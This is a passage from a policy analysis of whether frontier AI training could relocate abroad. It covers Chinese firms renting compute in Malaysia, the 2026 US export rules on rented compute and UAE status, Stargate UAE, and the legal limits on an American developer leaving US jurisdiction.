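Alibaba and ByteDance moved only their training workloads abroad. Alibaba stayed in Hangzhou and ByteDance in Beijing, and neither reincorporated or shipped a cluster out of China to use these data centres. They could move the work within months because someone else had already built the data centres. This is strong evidence that slow construction doesn't prevent relocation when a company can rent.

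A poor internet connection was not much of an obstacle to training abroad, because companies could carry their data on hard drives. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers from a Chinese company who flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of drives holding training data for a job on about 300 rented servers. If each server had the usual eight chips, the job used about 2,400, far fewer than a frontier run needs but enough to train a useful model.

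The companies trained abroad to use chips that they couldn't legally buy for use in China, not to escape AI safety rules. The timing after the H20 restriction fits that explanation. Training abroad wouldn't have freed them from China's generative AI rules, since those rules don't depend on where a model is trained.

The Financial Times also reported that Chinese rules barred companies from taking personal data out of the country, so they had to use data centres in China when they adapted a model with a Chinese customer's private data. Here a national law did keep some training in the country, although it regulated data rather than AI models.

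Chinese companies also had a much stronger incentive to train abroad than American developers have today. Training at home meant using weaker or fewer chips, which affected every model a company made. An American company that trains in Texas has access to the best chips and must publish some extra documents under California's SB 53. The Chinese case shows that companies can move training across a border to get chips, but access to chips gives American developers a reason to stay, unless the government restricts the training itself.

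### What the May 2026 guidance left open

The rule against selling advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies dates from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved most of it to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that a seller still needed a licence to supply chips to a company with a parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips were going to Malaysia or Germany. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) pointed out that the requirement had become stricter. The 2023 version applied only if the seller knew who the buyer's parent was, but BIS could now penalise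 a seller for an honest mistake.

The guidance was much less strict about data centres that already had the chips. Genuine operators that otherwise followed the regulations could keep using and servicing the chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells read this as an assurance for data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence.

The guidance also didn't mention rented computing power. Under the guidance, ByteDance clearly needed a licence to buy 1,000 advanced chips for its own building in Johor. If a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to ByteDance, the legal position was as uncertain as before, though BIS's old advice on cloud services suggested that the arrangement was legal.

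### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

The November rule ended most of that uncertainty for future shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, whoever owns them, so it applies to an American cloud company's data centre in Japan.

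BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip can perform per second with how many bits each operation uses. The limit is 12 million TPP across all the chips that such customers can use. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 B200s. Servers for 758 H100s would use about one megawatt. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit is therefore far below frontier scale, and ByteDance's reported plan for Malaysia is more than a hundred times the limit.

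A developer can't easily stay below the limit by splitting training across many sites. The rule adds up computing power across data centres that share work as a single system, even if only a digital network connects them. Sites working on the same training run would probably count as such a system.

Chinese companies can't easily avoid the rule by having another company rent the chips either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train models for a Chinese company. If a Singaporean start-up rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for Alibaba, the data centre would still be over the limit. Exporters must also find out whether the data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using spin-offs and restructuring to get around the rule. If the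 data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use.

Systems that only recommend products, services or content are exempt if the exporter reports them to BIS. ByteDance could therefore still rent foreign chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train Doubao. This distinction will be hard to enforce because both uses can run on identical hardware, and the data centre's customer knows best what the chips are doing.

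The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States because nobody has exported them. The National Law Review article notes that the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre. Training there would at least leave the chips within reach of American inspectors and courts.

### Existing data centres and the Remote Access Security Act

The rule also applies to chips that data centres already have. Data centres that were supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each application individually, so some training may continue with American permission.

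BIS makes the more disputed claim that the 2023 rule on sales "for an entity" from China has always covered a data centre if a Chinese company indirectly bought the chips or used more than half of its computing power. This reading and the new limit can give different results. A data centre that rents 2,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Alibaba is over the new limit, but Alibaba does not use most of its computing power. One that rents all of its 600 H100s to Alibaba is below the new limit, but on BIS's reading its supplier has needed a licence since 2023.

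Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS had advised exporters that cloud services were outside the regulations, and the May 2026 guidance gave no warning that many of the rental deals were already illegal. If BIS is right, companies that followed the common reading of the law now have violations to report.

BIS's power to regulate rented computing at all is also in doubt. BIS argues that when a data centre starts serving a prohibited customer, the chips' end use changes, which counts as a transfer that may need a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that this could affect chips installed long ago. The objection is that a Malaysian company selling a service in Malaysia hasn't moved any American goods. BIS has clearer authority to set conditions on new shipments, since licensing shipments is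 its basic job.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to cloud access. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had still not become law on 18 November, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A data centre operator challenging the November rule in court could cite that support to argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

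For most foreign data centres, the threat of losing future chips probably matters more than the legal argument. A Malaysian operator could ignore the deadline and keep renting its existing chips to ByteDance, but without new ones its data centre would soon be outdated. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a worse status under the export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

Chinese companies may also have less need to train abroad, in Malaysia for example, if US export licences let them buy better chips at home. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the agency's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and introduced case-by-case review.

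If the November rule works, Chinese customers will leave some large data centres in Johor, and the centres' owners will look for new tenants. An American developer would not need a licence to rent the chips already installed there, and it could move a training workload to Johor as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did.

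## The Gulf data centres

G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is building a 1,000-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. It is the largest test of the fifth premise, that chips remain under American control wherever Washington allows them to go. Washington can stop further deliveries, and American companies are due to operate the site. But since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy chips without the security conditions of its earlier licences, and no export rule prevents OpenAI from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi. The main obstacle to training one there now is that the data centre isn't finished.

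### The 2025 agreements and licences

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1,000-megawatt data centre. G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing it, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi* names OpenAI and Oracle as its joint operators.

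In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE could import up to 500,000 AI chips a year, a figure repeated in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that 1,000 megawatts can run roughly 500,000 chips. Imports at the full rate would therefore have filled the campus in about five years.

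The agreement did not itself authorise any shipments. The US government had just abandoned the Diffusion Rule, but older rules still required its approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

In September 2025, Microsoft got new licences for more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, adding to the more than 21,000 it already had in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Microsoft appears to have counted in equivalents of the A100, a 2020 chip with about a third of the H100's speed. If so, the new licences covered only about 7,500 chips of the latest type. The day before Microsoft announced the licences, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said nobody except the United States would have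 the most advanced chips.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute urged it to publish.

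Humain received some of its chips in December 2025. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington announced that the first Nvidia shipments had arrived in the UAE, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He presumably meant the first shipments to G42, since Microsoft already had chips there. Just Security could not find out how many chips G42 had received by July.

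### Iranian strikes and the cost of building in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, Reuters reported. By then, Iran's armed forces had also published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

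An executive at a state-owned AI company claimed in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that construction of Stargate UAE "never stopped". But four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the rest of the planned campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

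Spreading the campus out would make it less suitable for one enormous training run, but wouldn't rule one out. Fujairah, one of the emirates with mountains, is a little over 200 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a signal would take about a millisecond to reach it through optical fibre. The sites would need a very fast private network like the ones that link some American data centres. Wherever its sites were, the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

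The war has probably cancelled the UAE's financial advantage as well. Two people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's model of data-centre returns contributed to Just Security's article. The article assumes that the war delays a project by six months, adds 10 per cent to construction costs other than computing equipment, and requires insurance costing 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the US.

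A rough calculation shows why such modest changes are enough. Before the war, in the model, an Emirati project was worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one, or about $350 million for a 100-megawatt site worth $10 billion. The model's losses for shorter and longer delays suggest that a six-month delay might cost about $300 million. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the capital cost of the 1,000-megawatt site at $37.9 billion. On that basis, insurance for 100 megawatts would cost about $19 million a year, and higher construction costs would add about $76 million if a fifth of the capital cost is for things other than computing equipment.

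These assumptions are fairly mild. An owner whose data centre stopped earning for six months, as could easily happen after a strike like those on Amazon's sites, would lose much more. But the comparison also assumes that developers can train freely in the United States. If a new law delayed American projects by a year, the UAE would look more attractive again despite the war.

### What is running at the end of 2026

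Chip counts are a poor way to compare these projects because published estimates differ on how many chips a megawatt can run. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. The Middle East Institute's ratio implies that they need only 70 megawatts. The research firm TrendForce's estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* implies the same, with 100,000 chips using 200 megawatts. Part of the difference may be that some estimates include cooling and others don't.

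The table therefore converts the chip licences into megawatts, with a range where the estimates differ.

| Project or licence | Stage | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | Announced, with the layout under review | 5,000 |
| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | Under construction | 1,000 |
| First part of Stargate UAE | Due in 2026, not visibly operating | 200 |
| G42's November 2025 approval | Licensed, with an unknown number of chips delivered | 70–100 |
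| Humain's November 2025 approval | Licensed, with an unknown number of chips delivered | 70–100 |
| Microsoft's September 2025 licences | Licensed, with deliveries unknown | 15–170 |
| Microsoft's earlier chips in the UAE | In use by November 2025 | Under 30 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some capacity twice. G42's licensed chips, for example, may be for Stargate UAE. The table also leaves out Emirati data centres that have no comparable public figure.

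Stargate UAE is behind at least one of its schedules. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* forecast the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. El Colombiano described that part as almost finished, but Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 23 November. In satellite images, Epoch AI found two partly completed buildings, no clear sign of others and no computing equipment in operation. Satellite images can miss a recent start, so a few servers might be running by December, but there is no good evidence of a working frontier cluster.

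Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1,000 megawatts in early 2028, with computing power equal to about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by comparison, has 824 megawatts of computing equipment in operation. Stargate UAE would have more computing power than any site has today, but only about 55 per cent of what Epoch AI expects the largest site to have by early 2028.

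### Who can buy chips under the July 2026 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security changed the UAE's export status on 10 July 2026. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war against Iran, and its promise to prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match its AI data-centre investments with investments in the United States.

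The rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, most of whose members can buy advanced chips without a licence. But according to the Federal Register, BIS still requires a licence for the UAE unless the recipient and every end user is a government agency or a company on an approved list. The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for sensitive goods such as thermal cameras and some military items.

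| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
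| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list |

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The list includes Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power, but not Anthropic itself. It is unclear whether Anthropic would count as an end user if it rented a whole cluster from one of them.

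Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42 and argues that the United States has given away its oversight. Two law firms are more restrained. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasises that only approved organisations can get the chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens exceptions for recipients that BIS approves by name but doesn't abolish the licensing system.

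The law firms are right about an ordinary Emirati company, which still needs a licence for its first advanced chip. But Just Security is mostly right about G42. The rule sets no maximum number of chips for it, requires no review of individual shipments and contains no security standards for its data centres. BIS could impose such conditions through the earlier licences. The July rule may also have lifted the conditions on chips that G42 already had, because the export regulations generally release buyers from licence conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence.

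The National quotes Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, as saying that the company will keep its security system, which was designed with advice from the US government and Microsoft and covers both the physical diversion of chips and remote access to them. The system grew out of an assurance agreement between the US and UAE governments. That agreement may still give Washington leverage, but BIS could not punish G42 for breaking a promise under it as it could for breaking a licence condition.

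Some American oversight survived. Approval under the July rule doesn't override separate restrictions on particular users and uses, so G42 still can't buy chips for a company with a Chinese parent, for example. Just Security warned in July that Chinese companies would find it easier to rent computing power in the UAE, because the export licences that G42 no longer needed had limited such rentals. The November 2026 rule on rented compute closed much of that gap, because it also covers G42's own data centres.

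The November rule doesn't address Just Security's other concern, that the weights of American models may be easier to steal in the Gulf, where the US government now has less information and authority. It also doesn't affect an American developer that trains its own models there.

### The April 2027 deadline

G42's approval is temporary, and the rule is unclear about what the company has to do to keep it. The introduction to the rule in the Federal Register requires G42 and Core42 to apply for renewed approval if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding text doesn't mention their nationality and has their approval expire on that date unless BIS announces otherwise, so becoming U.S. companies might not be enough.

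Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define "US companies". According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts had never seen such a requirement and didn't know how seriously to take it. G42 could perhaps meet it by incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 declined to comment on its plans.

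These options would give the US government very different amounts of control. If G42 only registered in Delaware, Sheikh Tahnoun could remain in charge, and American agencies would gain little beyond easier legal access. If Americans owned a majority of G42, they could decide who rents the chips, and the US government could pressure them at home. But American ownership would bring G42 under the CLOUD Act, which would undermine one of its main products, computing power for governments that want to keep their data outside the reach of US law.

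If BIS let the approval expire, G42 would need a licence for further chips but could keep running the ones it had. The threat of expiry is therefore strongest while Stargate UAE is mostly empty. By early 2028 the site could have enough chips to train frontier models for some time without new deliveries, although it would fall behind newer sites.

The UAE could also do economic damage to the United States if Washington carried out the threat. EnterpriseAM notes that the country invests heavily in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, while Microsoft and the American private-equity company Silver Lake own stakes in G42. American policy could become stricter after a change of government. Just Security reports that the November 2025 approvals followed Sheikh Tahnoun's purchase of a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company that the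 families of Trump and his Middle East envoy had founded, and it expects political scrutiny of the deals to continue.

OpenAI's position is more secure than G42's because OpenAI's approval has no expiry date. The US government's power over OpenAI also depends less on chips, because OpenAI is an American company with its offices, most of its staff and most of its data centres in the United States. The July rule wouldn't stop OpenAI from training in Abu Dhabi to escape a ban that applied only in the United States. The government would have to act, which it could do by removing OpenAI from BIS's list.

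The fifth premise is therefore true only in the sense that Washington would have several ways to intervene. Permission to export chips does not by itself include control over what OpenAI or G42 trains with them.

### Training or inference

Most public descriptions suggest that the Gulf sites will mainly run models for customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* emphasises nationwide access to ChatGPT and says the project could supply computing power within a 2,000-mile radius, where up to half the world's population lives. Converge Digest mentions fast inference and scientific work. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has talked about connecting every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, and Microsoft was already using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

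Emirati officials have similar priorities. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as something the UAE could export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. TMTPost's article on the original announcement, *OpenAI Announces First Stargate Global Project in UAE*, also describes the campus as a source of computing power for developing countries. Just Security reports that Gulf officials had hoped in 2025 to train their own frontier models, but that Saudi officials were emphasising applications over new models even before the war.

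None of this is binding, so a company that describes a site as an inference centre could still train models there. Stargate UAE is due to use the same GB300 systems that developers use for training. If its first 200 megawatts had as much computing power per megawatt as Abilene, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days at 40 per cent of peak speed. OpenAI could also use the site for reinforcement learning alone.

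The US government's control over a training run also depends on who owns the chips. Oracle owns the ones that OpenAI uses in Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own those at Stargate UAE. The US government could stop a training run in Abilene by ordering OpenAI and Oracle to stop it. In Abu Dhabi, both companies would still have to obey such an order, but G42 could keep the chips and rent them to someone else, subject to the export rules. The Emirati government could also shut the site down or refuse to let American inspectors in.

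### Emirati and Saudi AI rules

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have a general AI law like the EU's or a licence requirement for large training runs. Both have laws on personal data and copyright that could apply to training, along with non-binding principles for the use of AI. Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own civil and commercial laws, also regulates autonomous systems that process personal data. A developer avoiding a US limit on training would therefore not face a similar limit in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government's wishes may matter more than its AI legislation, since its national security adviser controls the company building the data centre.

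Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centres. These data centres are often called data embassies, after an arrangement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, which has agreed to give them protection similar to an embassy's. If Estonia lost control of its own data centres, its government could keep working from the copies.

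The Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would extend this idea to businesses. The draft sets out three arrangements. In the first, a foreign government could run a data centre for its own use under its own law. In the second, it could authorise a company to run one under that law for other customers. In the third, a Saudi-based provider could host customers' data under the law of a foreign country approved by the Saudi government, and that country's courts could issue orders about the data. The first two would require an agreement between the governments.

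A data embassy under American law would not help an American developer escape that law. One under the law of a third country could be more useful, if that country had lighter rules and Saudi Arabia approved the embassy. But the draft law mainly covers who can demand access to data. Whether it would also determine which country's rules apply to training a model would depend on the final law and the agreements between governments.

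Chips in a data embassy would also count as being in Saudi Arabia under US export controls. Humain and American developers still need licences to send advanced chips there, because the July rule covers only the UAE. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for similar treatment.

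## Whether an American developer could leave

If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, it would have to obey orders from Washington because it would still be an American company. The sixth premise is that it couldn't escape those orders by moving the company abroad. This depends on a president who wants to stop the move. With such a president, the premise is probably true of a sudden departure, but less certain for a company that first spends several years building abroad. Most developers would gain little by leaving in late 2026, since federal AI policy rests largely on voluntary commitments.

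### What a complete exit requires

Redwood Research defines a complete exit as moving a developer's chips, employees, money and intellectual property out of the US government's reach. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to coordinate the move, so the government would almost certainly find out in time to act.

A company doesn't always need complete independence, though. To escape a law that applied only to companies with American headquarters, it could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. The US government could retaliate, but retaliation wouldn't be automatic. The company would also lose some privileges. For example, an American developer can currently receive advanced chips in Singapore without a licence, but it would need a licence if it moved its headquarters to Singapore.

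Employees would be the easiest part to move. American researchers can generally take jobs abroad, and former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral without any American attempt to stop them. But Redwood Research doubts that employees relying on memory could compete with companies that still had the code, weights and chips.

Money would be a harder problem, because a company under American sanctions would lose its American investors and bank accounts. Nearly every large foreign bank would also refuse to serve it, because those banks do business in the United States. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. If those figures are right, Anthropic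 would also owe more than $400 billion for computing power it might no longer be able to use.

### Building abroad instead of shipping chips

Taking chips out of the United States counts as an export, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. Redwood Research cites the restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei as a precedent. The government could probably stop a developer that tried to fly its clusters to Toronto.

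An American developer could move abroad without shipping its existing chips, by keeping its current clusters in Texas and having foreign subsidiaries build the new ones. Current rules allow this without a licence in most countries. If the developer's computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent rate for the whole world, and all the growth were abroad, 84 per cent of it would be outside the United States after two years. The developer could then change its nationality with far less to lose.

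Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a strong reaction. The US government would have plenty of time to notice, since large data centres need permits and investors. It could also give orders to the parent company in San Francisco until the company changed its nationality. After that, it could cut off the company's supply of new chips by threatening manufacturers' access to American equipment and software, and the company's existing clusters would soon fall behind.

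An American developer could therefore relocate gradually under today's rules, but only while the government tolerates it. The abandoned requirement that American cloud companies keep half their computing power in the United States would have made relocating much harder.

### Emergency powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, gives the president a second way to stop a developer from leaving. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. The president may then block or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest.

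A departing company could hardly avoid such transactions. Selling itself to a Canadian parent or transferring its patents to a subsidiary in Toronto would give foreigners an interest in its property. Many developers already have foreign investors. Redwood Research notes that the president could freeze these assets without the approval of Congress, but would need it to nationalise the company.

The requirement of a foreign threat is a formal obstacle, because the company deciding to leave would be American. The government could argue that the threat is a foreign state gaining control of frontier AI, and courts have rarely questioned a president's judgement about what counts as an emergency.

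Congress also wrote an exemption into IEEPA for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment, to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works with sanctioned countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that a lawsuit filed in June 2026 applies the exemption to an AI model and its outputs. If the courts agreed and treated model weights the same way, a president couldn't use IEEPA to keep a company's weights in the country. He could still freeze its money, and the export control statute has no such exemption.

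In February 2026 the US Supreme Court limited IEEPA in another way. President Trump had used the law to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the law didn't authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that when Congress means to grant the power to tax, it does so explicitly.

That reasoning doesn't help a departing developer much, because the statute explicitly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the Court contrasted such powers with taxation. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant, and Redwood Research also distinguishes taxes from outright restrictions.

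Another part of the decision might help a developer more. In it, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic and political importance, even in an emergency. He also considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A developer could point out that no president appears to have used it to stop an American company from moving abroad. But only two of the other eight justices joined that part, and the statute explicitly gives the president power to prohibit exports.

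### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Redwood Research also claims that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. This overstates the standing rules, since BIS has repealed the licence requirement for model weights. But an episode in June 2026 showed how quickly the government can create a new requirement.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a licence before exporting or transferring them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered access by foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models for all customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend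 access* (2026).

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment, according to Lawfare. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

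The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review also doubts that answering a customer's prompt is an export, because the customer never sees the model's weights or code. A developer leaving the country would have a weaker case against such an order, since it would be sending the weights abroad.

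R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and a file of model weights has none. That makes the controls weak against a thief, but the government can prosecute a company's executives. Redwood Research says a highly capable model would attract suspicion if it appeared abroad without a long training run beforehand.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). No court had ruled on the order by then, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a large developer obeys than of what the law permits.

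### Whether a president would stop it

Redwood Research expects the president, Congress and most of the public to oppose a developer leaving the country. Both parties describe American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and the government has bought a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

The government's approval of chip sales to China seems to count against this view. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are more advanced than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. Still, a government willing to supply Tencent might seem unlikely to treat an American company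 in Toronto as a threat.

Redwood Research replies that chip exports earn money for American companies and can increase other countries' reliance on American technology. The first point is only partly convincing, because a developer in Toronto would also buy Nvidia's chips. A better argument is that the US government can stop chip sales to a country later but can't easily make a company come back. A president could therefore approve the sales and block the departure without contradiction.

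A company's chance of leaving would also depend heavily on its relations with the president. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that the June order singled out the company because of this designation. A company on bad terms with the president would have the most reason to leave but would be the least likely to get permission, while one on good terms might be able to negotiate a gradual move.

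### Allies and orbit

Canada, Britain and other allies would be the obvious destinations, since they have skilled workers and can buy American chips. Redwood Research thinks the US government would try to block a move there too, perhaps by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying the company particular American services. The government has put heavy pressure on allies before, for example by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

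An ally might protect a frontier developer that moved there, because it would gain the company's taxes and technology. But few countries are rich enough to support such a company and independent enough to resist American pressure. Canada, for example, sends most of its exports to the United States. The European Union has more economic power and wants to depend less on American technology, but a developer that moved there would be more fully subject to the EU AI Act than it was before.

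Orbital data centres wouldn't offer an easy escape either. No orbital cluster of frontier size appears to exist, though the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, and SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and an American developer's satellites would normally be registered in the United States. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. Launching chips into space doesn't count as an export under US regulations, but transferring a satellite to a foreign owner can. Redwood Research notes that the chips would also come from the same US-controlled supply chain as those on the ground.

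### What the company would escape

Most developers have little federal AI regulation to escape. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to let the government review frontier models under a voluntary framework. The framework's text was not public when *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described it. In September six AI and chip companies signed another set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

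The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, is therefore one of the lighter regulators. A developer that moved to France would exchange voluntary federal commitments for binding European rules, and its obligations in California might well continue.

Developers have more reason to fear unpredictable executive action. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation considered his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. But a president who can shut down a model with a letter can also stop its developer from leaving, so the companies that object to these restrictions would find it hard to leave.

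### Past threats to leave

When AI companies have threatened to leave a place, they have mostly threatened to stop selling a product or to close an office there. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it.

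In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, arguing mainly that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of their uses. OpenAI stayed in California after Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

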